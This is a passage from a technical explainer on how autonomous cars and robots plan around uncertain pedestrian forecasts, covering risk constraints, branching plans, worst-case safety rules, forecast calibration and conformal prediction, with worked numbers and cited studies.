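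A deterministic forecast puts the pedestrian either in the car's way or out of it, so p can only be 1 or 0. In the previous section's example, where the predicted mean is 0.7 m outside the car's strip, a standard deviation of 0.3 m makes the risk 1%. That is ten times the threshold, but a planner that receives only the mean drives on. Engineers usually add a safety margin, for example by treating the strip as 0.9 m wider on each side. The car then brakes for this pedestrian, but not for one whose predicted mean is 1.5 m outside the strip with a standard deviation of 1.13 m, where the risk is 9%. A margin that grew with the expected error would catch both cases, but setting it requires a distribution of the error, which makes the forecast probabilistic.

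The vehicle also has choices other than braking now or never braking. The table uses invented costs for the woman who may stop at the kerb or keep walking.

| Plan | Cost if she stops | Cost if she crosses | Expected cost, 1% chance of crossing | Expected cost, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed whatever happens | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Brake gently now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep speed, brake hard if she steps out | 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

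The simple rule compares only the first two rows. The third plan is better than gentle braking whenever the chance of crossing is below 5%, so the option to decide later raises the threshold fiftyfold. The car has this option only while it can still stop in time.

Every planner makes a trade-off like this, often through weights in a formula. If a collision counts as a million times as bad as braking, the planner should brake whenever the probability of collision exceeds one in a million. At probabilities that small, the Gaussian and Laplace forecasts compared earlier differ greatly. Many planners therefore limit the risk of collision instead of assigning it a weight.

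### Model predictive control

A car must choose a sequence of accelerations and steering angles, not one of three plans. Model predictive control (MPC) does this by repeating four steps, typically ten or twenty times a second:

1. Measure the car's position and speed, and get a new forecast from the predictor.
2. Find the cheapest sequence of controls for the next few seconds that satisfies all the constraints.
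3. Carry out the first control.
4. Discard the rest and start again.

Nayak and Eskandarian formulate the second step as minimising

‖x_H − r_H‖²_P + Σₖ ( ‖xₖ − rₖ‖²_Q + ‖uₖ‖²_R + ‖uₖ₊₁ − uₖ‖²_S ),

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), limits on the controls, and a collision constraint. Here xₖ is the robot's state (position, heading and speed) at step k, rₖ is the state it would ideally have, uₖ is the control, and f is a model of how the vehicle moves. The matrices P, Q, R and S are weights. They penalise straying from the goal, straying from the route, using force and changing the controls abruptly. Nayak and Eskandarian plan 12 steps of 0.4 seconds and weight abrupt changes 100 times as heavily as force, which makes for a smooth ride.

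With a single-path forecast, the collision constraint keeps the vehicle a minimum distance from one predicted pedestrian position at each time step. A planner can use a forecast distribution in its constraints or its cost function.

### Limits on risk, sampled futures and the worst outcomes

A chance constraint keeps the collision probability below a limit δ, and for a Gaussian forecast it becomes the clearance described in the previous section. Its main weakness is that a collision at 5 km/h counts the same as one at 50 km/h.

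Scenario methods replace the formula with draws. The planner samples N trajectories for each pedestrian and requires the plan to avoid all of them. A fixed plan with a true risk of 1% has only a 5% chance of avoiding 299 independent draws, so 299 clean draws give 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. This reasoning fails once the planner has optimised the plan against the same draws, because it will have found a path that just squeezes past them. For a convex problem with d free variables, a standard sufficient number is

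N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d),

where ε is the risk limit and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Twelve steps with two controls each make d = 24, and the same 1% limit and 95% confidence then require about 5,400 draws. Avoiding a pedestrian is not a convex problem, since the car may pass on either side, so planners usually fix the side first.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. For a loss L and a share β of worst outcomes, it equals

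CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / β }.

Suppose a planner tests two plans against 100 sampled futures and uses the square of the impact speed in km/h as the loss. The first plan hits the pedestrian in five futures at 5 km/h, and the second hits in two futures at 40 km/h. A chance constraint of 5% allows both, and a planner that minimised the collision probability would choose the second. The CVaR of the worst 5% is 25 for the first plan and 640 for the second, so a planner that minimised CVaR would choose the first. When the tail fraction β is 1, CVaR equals the expected loss, and as β shrinks it approaches the loss in the worst sampled future. A planner that uses CVaR still depends on the predictor to sample high-loss futures at realistic rates.

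### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. Let h be the distance to the pedestrian minus the required clearance. The constraint is

hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ) · hₖ, with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.2 and steps of 0.4 seconds, a robot 10 m outside the clearance may move at most 2 m closer in the next step, a closing speed of 5 m/s. At 4 m the limit falls to 2 m/s, so the robot has to slow down early. Nayak and Eskandarian use the forecast distribution to set the clearance, which is the sum of the two body radii and one standard deviation of the forecast.

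They compared the barrier function with a chance constraint and a hard constraint, which requires h ≥ 0. A simulated robot moved among 20 pedestrians who followed recorded paths, with five runs per method. With the barrier function, the robot travelled 16.8 m and reached its goal in 10.8 seconds. With the hard constraint, it travelled 38.1 m and took 20 seconds. With the chance constraint, it reached the goal in only 60% of runs.

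The gap between the barrier function and the hard constraint is odd, because the barrier function is stricter for a robot that starts outside the clearance. The hard constraint's longer route must have another cause, perhaps that the robot reacts late and gets boxed in. The barrier function also helps when a widening forecast puts the robot inside the clearance, because it only requires the robot to reduce the overlap step by step, while the hard constraint has no solution. Five runs are too few to tell these explanations apart.

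### Risk as a cost in sampling-based control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) draws hundreds of random variations on the previous plan, simulates each one, and averages them, without needing gradients or a solver. Each variation's weight is proportional to exp(−S/λ), where S is its cost and λ sets how strongly low-cost variations dominate the average. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* draws 400 2-second variations 20 times a second. It uses a λ of 0.25, so a variation whose cost is 0.5 higher than the best one's gets 14% of the best one's weight.

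Risk enters that planner twice. It adds the predicted collision probabilities, multiplied by a weight, to each variation's cost, and it rejects any variation whose probability exceeds a limit at any step. Xue and colleagues use only a cost,

Σₜ [ ln(1 + exp((Pₜ − δ)/τ)) ]²,

where Pₜ is an upper bound on the collision probability at step t and τ sets how sharply the penalty starts. The cost is close to zero while Pₜ is well below δ and grows with the square of the excess above it. The robot therefore always has a best plan, even when every plan breaks the limit, but δ is no longer a guarantee. MPPI's averaging has a danger of its own. If half of the cheap variations pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, their average can lead straight into the pedestrian.

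### When no path is permitted

Once a scene is complex enough, a planner with strict limits can judge every forward path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

A wide forecast can leave stopping as the only allowed manoeuvre, even on an ordinary street. Suppose a man is walking along the pavement 1.5 m from the strip the car will sweep, and the risk limit is 5% at each step. In the illustrative walking model, the probability that he is in the strip is 9% three seconds ahead and 22% five seconds ahead. The car therefore cannot plan to pass him at either time, although nearly everyone in his position keeps walking along the pavement. With people on both sides of the road, only stopping is allowed.

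Replanning solves much of this if the planner applies the risk limit only to actions it can no longer change. The car can keep going while it is still able to stop before the man's position, so it needs a confident forecast only at the last moment for braking. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes hard can wait until 1.5 seconds before it would reach him. By then the forecast's standard deviation is 0.46 m and the risk is below 0.1%, so the car passes. A car limited to braking at 3 m/s² must decide 2.8 seconds ahead, when the risk is 7%, so it slows down.

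How far ahead a vehicle plans matters for the same reason. In a small test by Nayak and Eskandarian, a robot that planned 1.6 seconds ahead did not reach its goal. When it planned 3.2 seconds ahead, it took a 16.9 m route, and at 4.8 seconds it took a more cautious route of 22.7 m.

Overstating the uncertainty in pedestrian forecasts also slows a robot down. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* compared forecasts that understated the pedestrians' spread with forecasts that overstated it. In the densest simulated crowd, overstating it raised the robot's success rate from 88% to 95% but lengthened the average trip from 47 to 57 seconds. When the robot also overstated the uncertainty of its own position, it drove faster and its success rate fell to 67%, because the two spreads together diluted the calculated collision probability.

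A planner can also avoid freezing because its collision constraint has stopped working. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues placed a robot in 268 scenes from recorded pedestrian data, using several predictors. The robot froze in at most 7% of the scenes from any one dataset but hit someone in 5% to 29%. With their risk limit of 20% and combined body radius of 0.4 m, the risk constraint has no effect once the forecast's standard deviation exceeds 0.63 m, which the illustrative model reaches after about two seconds. After that, the robot only has to stay at least 0.8 m from the predicted mean. Some of the collisions are also artificial, because the recorded pedestrians could not step aside.

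### Plans that branch

An ordinary plan is a single sequence of controls, which has to suit every future at once. A branching plan has a common start and then a separate continuation for each mode. In Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, the planner minimises

Σₘ p(m) · Σₜ cₘ(xₘ(t), uₘ(t)),

subject to the collision constraint in every branch m, and to uₘ(t) being the same in all branches until the branching time. The probabilities p(m) affect only the cost. The constraints hold however unlikely a branch is, so during the common start the car must always be able to stop for anyone who might cross.

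The woman at the kerb shows why the branches of a plan share a common start. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 42 m, or 3 seconds, from her path. She reaches the kerb in 1.4 seconds, and only then does the car learn whether she is stopping. If it has kept its speed, it must start braking hard within 0.1 seconds to stop in time. If it began braking gently at once, it has 0.8 seconds. A branching planner can choose to brake gently now and decide later whether to brake hard, without a special rule for kerbs.

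Phiquepal and Toussaint tested the method in simulation with pedestrians beside a street, some of whom crossed. The car planned 5 seconds ahead, and its plan branched after 1 second. With several pedestrians, each branch covers the case where a different person is the nearest one to cross. If three people each have a 15% chance of crossing, there is a 61% chance that the road stays clear. They compared the method with a planner that prepared to stop for everyone whose intention was uncertain, and with one that was given the pedestrians' future movements. The table gives average speeds over 30 minutes of driving.

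| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Prepares to stop for everyone | Branching plan | Knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 28 km/h | 39 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 20 | 25% | 21 km/h | 27 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 80 | 1% | 18 km/h | 31 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 80 | 5% | 15 km/h | 26 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 80 | 25% | 10 km/h | 14 km/h | 15 km/h |

Branching helps most when few people cross, which is the usual situation on a street. When a quarter of a dense crowd crosses, someone is nearly always in the way, so even perfect knowledge of what pedestrians will do adds little. Most of the gain from branching came from the second branch. Plans with five branches took 20 ms to compute, compared with 4 ms for the single path.

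The method also worked for steering in a second test, where the car drove past about 900 possible obstacles, most of them false detections. When 90% were false, branching closed 65% of the gap in cost between a planner that swerved for every obstacle and one that knew which were real.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The simulated predictor supplied the crossing probabilities, and the plan assumes that each person's intention becomes clear after one second. Someone who hesitates at the kerb breaks that assumption repeatedly, but the car can still stop because the constraint covers both branches. The constraint does not protect someone who does something neither branch describes, such as turning back halfway across.

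### Pedestrians who react to the car

The methods described so far fix the forecast before the car chooses its plan, but a pedestrian may take a braking car as an invitation to cross. Phiquepal and Toussaint acknowledge that their planner does not account for this reaction.

A planner can account for the pedestrian's reaction to the car by replacing the forecast p(y), where y is the pedestrian's future path, with p(y | u), which depends on the car's plan u. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb crosses with probability 20% if the car keeps its speed and 80% if it visibly slows. A forecast that averages the two gives 50% whatever the car does. This overstates the risk of keeping speed. It also fails to show the danger of the worst plan, which is to slow down enough that the pedestrian starts to cross and then speed up again.

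Trautman and Krause attributed freezing to interaction, and reported that individual predictions and their uncertainty "have little to do with the frozen robot problem". According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), cautious forecasts can together block every path, but even perfect forecasts of each person would not free a robot that has no model of cooperation. In a packed corridor, there may be no gap until the robot moves towards people and they make room for it.

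In a later study, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman and colleagues tested a planner that models this cooperation. It did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control at nearly one person per square metre. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a purely reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

The case for cooperation is weaker on the road. Few streets are that crowded, and a slow robot that wrongly expects someone to step aside does far less harm than a car. The data are also misleading. Drivers slow down when they see that someone is about to cross, so in recordings pedestrians tend to wait when cars keep their speed. A predictor trained on these recordings can learn that keeping speed makes people wait, and a planner that relies on it will drive at people to clear the road. Determining whether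 keeping speed actually makes people wait requires experiments or a causal model, because more recordings of the same kind would repeat the pattern.

A planner can instead guard against errors in the conditional probabilities. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulates a vehicle and a human at a road crossing, with a tree of possible responses, and sets up three planners. The robust planner applies the collision constraint to every response, however improbable. The stochastic planner uses the true probabilities, which are known only in simulation. The distributionally robust planner estimates the probabilities and seeks a plan that stays acceptable for any distribution close to the estimate. It can come closer to the stochastic planner as the estimate improves.

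### People no sensor has detected

Someone hidden behind a parked van has no track, so no predictor can forecast that person's path. The car can only choose a speed at which it could cope if someone appeared. Suppose a person enters the car's strip T seconds after becoming visible. A car that is closer than v · T passes first, and any other car has to stop. The worst case is a car exactly v · T away, which can stop only if

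v ≤ 2a · (T − τ),

where a is the braking rate and τ is the delay before the brakes take hold. The table uses 7 m/s² and 0.5 seconds, and ignores the length of the car, so a person could still run into its side.

| Distance from where the person becomes visible to the car's strip | Highest safe speed, walking at 1.4 m/s | Highest safe speed, running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11 km/h | none |
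| 2 m | 47 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 3 m | 83 km/h | 25 km/h |

No speed is safe in the top right cell because the runner reaches the strip before the brakes start to slow the car. A car that always followed the last column would drive very slowly past every parked vehicle, so it also needs a probability that somebody is there.

The probability that a child runs out has to be estimated from the place and the time. As an invented example, suppose a car can pass a 30 m queue at 17 mph or at 10 mph, which takes 2.8 seconds longer. Its designers consider the extra harm of a collision at the higher speed equal to 100,000 seconds of delay. If a child runs out once in 100,000 such queues, slowing down prevents harm equal to 1 second of delay on average, which doesn't justify the 2.8 seconds. If it happens once in 1,000, as it might outside a school in the morning, slowing down prevents harm equal to 100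 seconds. The cues NHTSA listed in Santa Monica were a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which a car can detect before anyone steps out.

### Worst-case rules

Instead of using probabilities, a planner can use a reachable set, which contains every position a pedestrian could occupy at a given time. If the only assumption is a top speed w, the set after t seconds is a disc of radius w · t around the pedestrian's current position. The planner requires the car to stay out of the set or to be stationary when the set reaches it. A top speed of 3 m/s gives a radius of 3 m after one second, whereas the illustrative Gaussian puts 95% of the probability within 0.6 m of the mean.

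Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a less strict rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) does not promise that the car will never be in a collision, only that it will never cause one. It turns duties such as keeping a safe distance into formulas. For a car approaching something stationary in its lane, the required distance is

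d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)² / (2b),

where ρ is the response time, α is the hardest the car might accelerate during that time, and b is the braking it can count on. At 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, α = 2 m/s² and b = 7 m/s², the distance is 23 m. When the distance becomes too short, the car must brake. RSS also requires care where the view is blocked, by assuming a speed for road users who may be hidden.

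IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, applies to safety models of this kind. It lists the aspects of other road users' behaviour for which a model must assume limits, such as top speed, acceleration and response time. It leaves the values of those limits to developers and regulators.

Worst-case rules do not need calibrated probabilities. This is useful because, as the tests by Cheng and colleagues showed, nobody can yet check a predicted probability of one in 100 million. A vague forecast also cannot make the rules less strict, and an engineer can prove that a plan obeys them.

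The rules still depend on probability, because the limits on "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, the standard's term, depend on how often people do things. Assuming that a hidden child runs at 3 m/s instead of 5 m/s means judging how rare the faster child is, and the model then rules that child out entirely. Below the limit, every behaviour counts equally, so a man reading his phone at a bus stop requires as much room as a child chasing a ball. RSS also sets out who is to blame, and a car can be blameless in a collision that it could have made less severe by driving more slowly.

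Worst-case checks are better suited to the near part of the forecast, while later parts need probabilities. In the last second or so before braking becomes unavoidable, reachable sets are small and mistakes are irreversible, so a worst-case check restricts the car little and protects against a bad forecast. Further ahead, the sets fill the street, and the car needs probabilities to decide whether to slow down. Phiquepal and Toussaint's planner similarly uses probabilities in its cost function but not in its constraints.

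### What Waymo says about its cars

Waymo's public descriptions fit this division. The company says on its website that its software predicts "the many possible paths" that other road users may take, and then chooses a trajectory, speed and lane. It does not say whether the planner weights those paths by probability, or how much risk the planner accepts.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one large model takes in camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Such a design could in principle learn how people respond to the car. A separate onboard validation layer then checks each trajectory, which Waymo says is possible because the model also outputs explicit objects and road features. Waymo does not explain what test a trajectory must pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether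 it uses worst-case limits, probabilities or both.

Waymo has said more about how it judges its cars' decisions. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, a model of a careful and competent driver. It simulates how such a driver updates beliefs as a situation develops, handles uncertainty about other people's intentions, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, covered only when a driver would react. Both models are benchmarks and do not drive the car. A benchmark for evasive manoeuvres also does not resolve the dispute over approach speed in Santa Monica.

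Independent emergency braking is the last layer. Waymo says its cars have backup collision avoidance systems that watch the road ahead and behind for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond. A second computer can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Waymo does not say how the backup decides to brake. In a common design, the system calculates the deceleration needed to stop from speed v in the remaining distance d, v²/(2d), and brakes when this approaches the maximum the tyres allow. At 50 km/h, stopping within 20 m requires 4.8 m/s². The calculation uses the object's present position and perhaps a constant-velocity forecast for about a second, not the main predictor's distribution. To avoid braking for people who are about to stop at the kerb, such a system has to wait until a collision is nearly certain, so it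 often reduces the impact speed instead of preventing the crash.

The Volvo in Tempe had a factory-fitted system of this kind, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB's final report describes Volvo's simulations of the crash with the system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

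## Checking and correcting the stated uncertainty

A planner that limits the collision probability to 5% succeeds only if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a calibrated predictor draws a 90% region for each of many pedestrians, about 90% of them end up inside their regions. Checking this takes thousands of forecasts and recordings of where the pedestrians went, because a single pedestrian is either inside the region or outside it.

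Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) gives the example of someone who forecasts the same chance of rain every day and is calibrated if that figure equals the share of rainy days. Similarly, a predictor could give everyone who approaches a certain kerb a 30% chance of crossing and be right on average, but a car could not use it to tell which pedestrians are more likely to cross. A useful forecast is also sharp, meaning narrow. The usual measure of sharpness is the spread of the forecast or the area of its 95% region, and the goal is the narrowest region that still contains the stated share of people.

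### Errors in units of the predicted spread

For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and covariance Σ, the test starts from the squared Mahalanobis distance between the mean and the true position y:

d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

If the forecast has no correlation between the two coordinates, d² is (ex/σx)² + (ey/σy)², where ex and ey are the errors in metres. Suppose σx is 0.5 m, σy is 0.3 m, and the pedestrian ends up 0.6 m from the mean in each direction. Then d² = 1.44 + 4 = 5.44, so the pedestrian is 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. The 0.6 m error in y adds more to d² than the same error in x because σy is smaller.

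If the forecasts are right, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

P(d² ≤ c) = 1 − exp(−c/2).

| Size of region | Limit on d² | Share of positions inside an ellipse | Share inside the same interval on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 | 39% | 68% |
| 2σ | 4 | 86% | 95% |
| 2.45σ | 6 | 95% | 98.6% |
| 3σ | 9 | 99% | 99.7% |

The rule that two standard deviations cover 95% of cases holds only in one dimension. A planner that treats the 2σ ellipse as a 95% region leaves out 14% of pedestrians instead of the intended 5%. The last column does apply to the earlier example of the car's long strip, where only the sideways position matters.

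Delta ESV ("empirical sigma value") is the observed share minus the ideal share. If 280 of 1,000 pedestrians fall inside their 1σ ellipses, where 393 should, Delta ESV at 1σ is −0.11. A negative value means the regions are too small and the predictor is overconfident, and a positive value means they are too large. If a predictor outputs half the true σ, only 12%, 39% and 68% of pedestrians fall inside its 1σ, 2σ and 3σ ellipses.

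### Testing mixtures and samples

The test works with any density, including a mixture of Gaussians, which has no single ellipse. Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications*, draw many samples from the forecast and count how many have a density at least as high as the true position's. If 70% do, the true position is on the edge of the 70% region. Over many pedestrians, 70% of the true positions should lie within their 70% regions, and likewise for every other level.

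They compare the observed and stated shares at 99 levels and at every forecast step. Their average reliability is 100% minus the mean gap between the two shares, and their minimum reliability is 100% minus the largest gap. They ask for an average reliability of at least 95% and a minimum reliability of at least 90%. The table gives their results on the ETH/UCY recordings, with the best-of-20 average error for comparison.

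| Predictor | Average reliability | Minimum reliability | Best-of-20 ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 64.9% | 30.9% | 0.30 |
| Social-Implicit | 82.7% | 62.5% | 0.33 |
| FlowChain | 86.5% | 62.2% | 0.29 |
| MID | 84.6% | 65.9% | 0.21 |
| Their own mixture network | 91.1% | 72.5% | 0.26 |

None of the five models meets the standard. MID has the smallest error, but its stated and observed shares differ by 15 percentage points on average.

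Their network did better on four larger traffic datasets, with 95.6% and 88.0%. It uses a pedestrian's velocity as well as position, so it can produce a forecast from a very short track. When observation was cut from 2 seconds to 0.1 seconds, however, average reliability fell from 95.2% to 86.7%, and the 95% regions grew by about 70%. The forecast for a child who has just come out from behind a car is therefore wider and less reliable. Half a second of observation recovered most of the loss.

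### Does training on NLL produce calibrated forecasts?

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. *DD-MDN* (Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues, 2026) relies on this, and its mixture predictor learns its spread from NLL with no later correction. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that NLL training often leaves the spread too small or too large. They say the network can lower the loss more easily by improving the mean than by learning the covariance, and that the d² term in the loss pushes d² towards zero, although a calibrated forecast should produce a wide range of d² values.

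The argument about d² is only partly right, because the loss also contains the logarithm of the spread. Suppose we multiply every predicted covariance by a factor s. Apart from a constant, the average loss becomes

mean(d²)/(2s) + log s,

which is lowest when s = mean(d²)/2. A network that has fully minimised NLL therefore has an average d² of 2 on its training data, exactly the chi-squared average. But many different distributions have an average of 2, and NLL can settle on the wrong one if the predictor can only output a single Gaussian.

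For example, with the best single Gaussian for the two possible positions of the woman at the kerb, 68% of pedestrians in her situation should be within 1σ of the mean along this line, but only 55% are. Practically all of them are within 2σ, although only 95% should be. The forecast is overconfident at 1σ and underconfident at 2σ, and no change to σ corrects both.

Overfitting is the other cause. A network that has nearly memorised its training tracks makes small errors on them, so it learns a small σ. It still predicts a small σ for new people, even though its errors on them are larger.

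The results for DD-MDN fit this explanation. On the small ETH scene, its average reliability was 91.8%, compared with 84.4% and 85.9% for two accuracy-focused predictors. With at least 40,000 examples from each dataset, it reached 98% to 99% on two German intersection datasets and 94% on the Stanford Drone Dataset. NLL training thus comes close to calibration when the mixture is flexible and data is plentiful. However, Hetzel and Turacan's group still found DD-MDN's forecasts too wide in crowded scenes.

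### A loss that targets the whole curve

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues replaced NLL with a loss that compares the distribution of d² directly with the chi-squared curve. At each forecast step they compute d² for all pedestrians in the training batch. Counting how many fall below a threshold is no use for training, because the count does not change smoothly with the network's weights. They therefore spread each value into a narrow bump and add the bumps up, a method called kernel density estimation. This gives a smooth estimate F̂(c) of the share of pedestrians with d² below c. The loss is

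L = β · (1/k) Σⱼ |F̂(cⱼ) − (1 − exp(−cⱼ/2))| + (1/N) Σᵢ |μᵢ − yᵢ|,

where the k thresholds cⱼ are 0.01 apart and N is the number of pedestrians. The first term penalises miscalibration. The second pulls each mean μᵢ towards the true position yᵢ, which the first alone would not do. The weight β lies between 1 and 4, depending on the network.

The first term pools all pedestrians at a given time step, so regions that are too large for people walking along a pavement can offset regions that are too small for people hesitating at a kerb.

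The experiments use four Gaussian predictors, each trained once with NLL and once with the new loss, with the architecture unchanged: a plain recurrent network (an LSTM), Social-LSTM, which also takes in neighbouring pedestrians, and the graph networks Social-STGCNN and DSTIGCN. A fifth predictor is Social-LSTM trained with NLL plus a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. The data came from the ETH and HOTEL scenes of the ETH dataset and the ZARA and UNIV scenes of the UCY dataset, with 70% of each scene's recording used for training and the rest for testing. The table shows the results for Social-LSTM with each of its three losses, averaged over the scenes.

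| Training loss | ADE (m) | Inside 1σ (ideal 39%) | Inside 2σ (ideal 86%) | Inside 3σ (ideal 99%) | Mean size of Delta ESV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.95 | 54% | 79% | 89% | 0.120 |
| NLL and distance penalty | 1.27 | 75% | 92% | 96% | 0.248 |
| New loss | 0.77 | 48% | 84% | 94% | 0.070 |

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues call the NLL version overconfident, but too many pedestrians fall near its predicted mean as well as far from it. *RetroMotion* also found this sharp peak and fat tail. For a car, the tail matters most. With NLL, 11% of pedestrians were outside the 3σ ellipse, where about 1% should be. The new loss cut this to 6%, and the distance penalty cut it further, to 4%, despite having the worst average size of Delta ESV. That average covers 100 confidence levels, so it mostly reflects the middle of the distribution.

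Across four networks and four scenes, the new loss brought the mean Delta ESV closer to zero in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Social-STGCNN on ETH, where the mean rose from 0.107 to 0.162. Results were weaker on unfamiliar scenes. When DSTIGCN was trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, its average Delta ESV was 0.152 with the new loss and 0.196 with NLL, compared with 0.056 and 0.109 when the training and test data came from the same scene. On ZARA, the new loss did worse than NLL in this cross-dataset test.

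### What calibration did for the planner

The planning tests used the robot, the 268 scenes and the model predictive controller from the previous section. The table shows six of the 16 comparisons, with the NLL result before the arrow and the new loss's result after it.

| Predictor and scene | Mean size of Delta ESV | Success | Collisions | Change in navigation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN, UNIV | 0.132 → 0.056 | 71% → 85% | 29% → 15% | +1% |
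| Plain LSTM, ETH | 0.119 → 0.049 | 77% → 91% | 16% → 9% | none |
| DSTIGCN, ETH | 0.157 → 0.060 | 80% → 91% | 20% → 9% | +107% |
| Social-LSTM, ZARA | 0.177 → 0.046 | 82% → 84% | 16% → 12% | +38% |
| Social-LSTM, HOTEL | 0.113 → 0.102 | 95% → 91% | 5% → 9% | +16% |
| Social-LSTM, ETH | 0.091 → 0.088 | 86% → 82% | 9% → 16% | −8% |

The success rate rose in ten comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Weighted by the number of scenes, it rose from about 83% to 86%. Social-STGCNN's gain of 14 points on UNIV represents seven of 52 scenes, and Social-LSTM's loss of four points on ETH represents two of 44. In both Social-LSTM comparisons where success fell, calibration had barely improved, which supports the claim that only large improvements in calibration help the planner. But success also fell for DSTIGCN on HOTEL and for Social-STGCNN on ETH, where calibration got worse too.

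The robot took longer in 13 of the 16 comparisons because larger regions made it detour or wait. It also kept farther from people. With Social-STGCNN on UNIV, the share of time it spent within 0.6 m of somebody fell from 15% to 8%.

The most puzzling result is DSTIGCN on ETH, where the new loss nearly tripled the average error, from 1.14 to 3.25 m, yet the robot collided less than half as often. Errors that large require a σ well over 0.63 m, the value at which this planner's risk constraint stops working. The improvement must have come from the planner's other safeguard, a penalty that rises as the robot gets closer to a pedestrian, measured in standard deviations. This penalty makes the robot more cautious around vague forecasts, so the drop in collisions does not show that the planner used a correct collision probability.

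### Conformal prediction

A simpler remedy is to correct the predictor after training. If the average d² on held-out recordings is 3.2, multiplying every covariance by 1.6 lowers the average to 2. Xue and colleagues choose SCOPE's scaling factors in a similar way, by minimising the NLL of whole trajectories on held-out data. Rescaling corrects the size of the regions but assumes their shape is right.

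Conformal prediction needs no such assumption, and it works for a predictor that outputs a single path. It takes five steps:

1. Set aside recordings that the predictor did not see in training, here of k = 19 pedestrians.
2. Run the predictor on each and measure its error, here 2.4 seconds ahead. Sorted, the errors in metres are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4.
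3. Choose the acceptable share of misses δ, here 10%, and calculate the rank p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here p = 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. Take the p-th smallest error, 1.6 m, as the radius.
5. Draw a circle of that radius around each new forecast.

If the new pedestrian's error comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, so the circle contains the pedestrian with a probability of at least 90%. The error used for the ranking is called the nonconformity score. This guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the predictor, but a bad predictor produces a large circle. In a test on vehicles, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated a forecast that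 assumed constant speed and heading. The radius grew from about 1 m at 0.5 seconds to 27 m at 6 seconds, which is wider than most streets.

A smaller δ requires more data. With δ = 5%, the radius in the example is the largest error, 2.4 m. With δ = 1%, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method returns an infinite radius. Cheng and colleagues want a limit of one in 100 million, which would need about 100 million recordings.

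### Many time steps

The 90% applies to a single time step, but a planner needs the pedestrian to stay inside the circles throughout the forecast. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses the union bound to cover all the steps together. If δ is the total allowed probability that the pedestrian leaves the circles, the method calibrates the circle for each of the T time steps with δ/T. With 12 steps and a total of 10%, each step is allowed 0.83%, which requires at least 119 calibration recordings.

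Their controller then keeps the car at least the safety distance plus the conformal radius from each predicted position. Because it replans at every step, the safety guarantee depends only on the circles one step ahead, which are the smallest. The guarantee also requires the controller to find a permitted plan at every step, which may be impossible on a crowded street.

One test of the circles used simulated groups of three pedestrians, with 2,000 trajectories for calibration and 20 steps covering 2.5 seconds. At most 5% of trajectories were allowed to leave their circles. Of 500 test trajectories, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside throughout, so the circles were larger than necessary.

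In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians 100 times and came too close to a pedestrian in one run, while the 5% limit (δ) allowed five. Each run had 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided δ by only 30 because they had 1,500 calibration trajectories. Dividing by 60 would have made each radius equal to the largest error in the calibration set. They also let the controller relax the distance constraint when it could not find a plan that met it, which the theorem does not cover.

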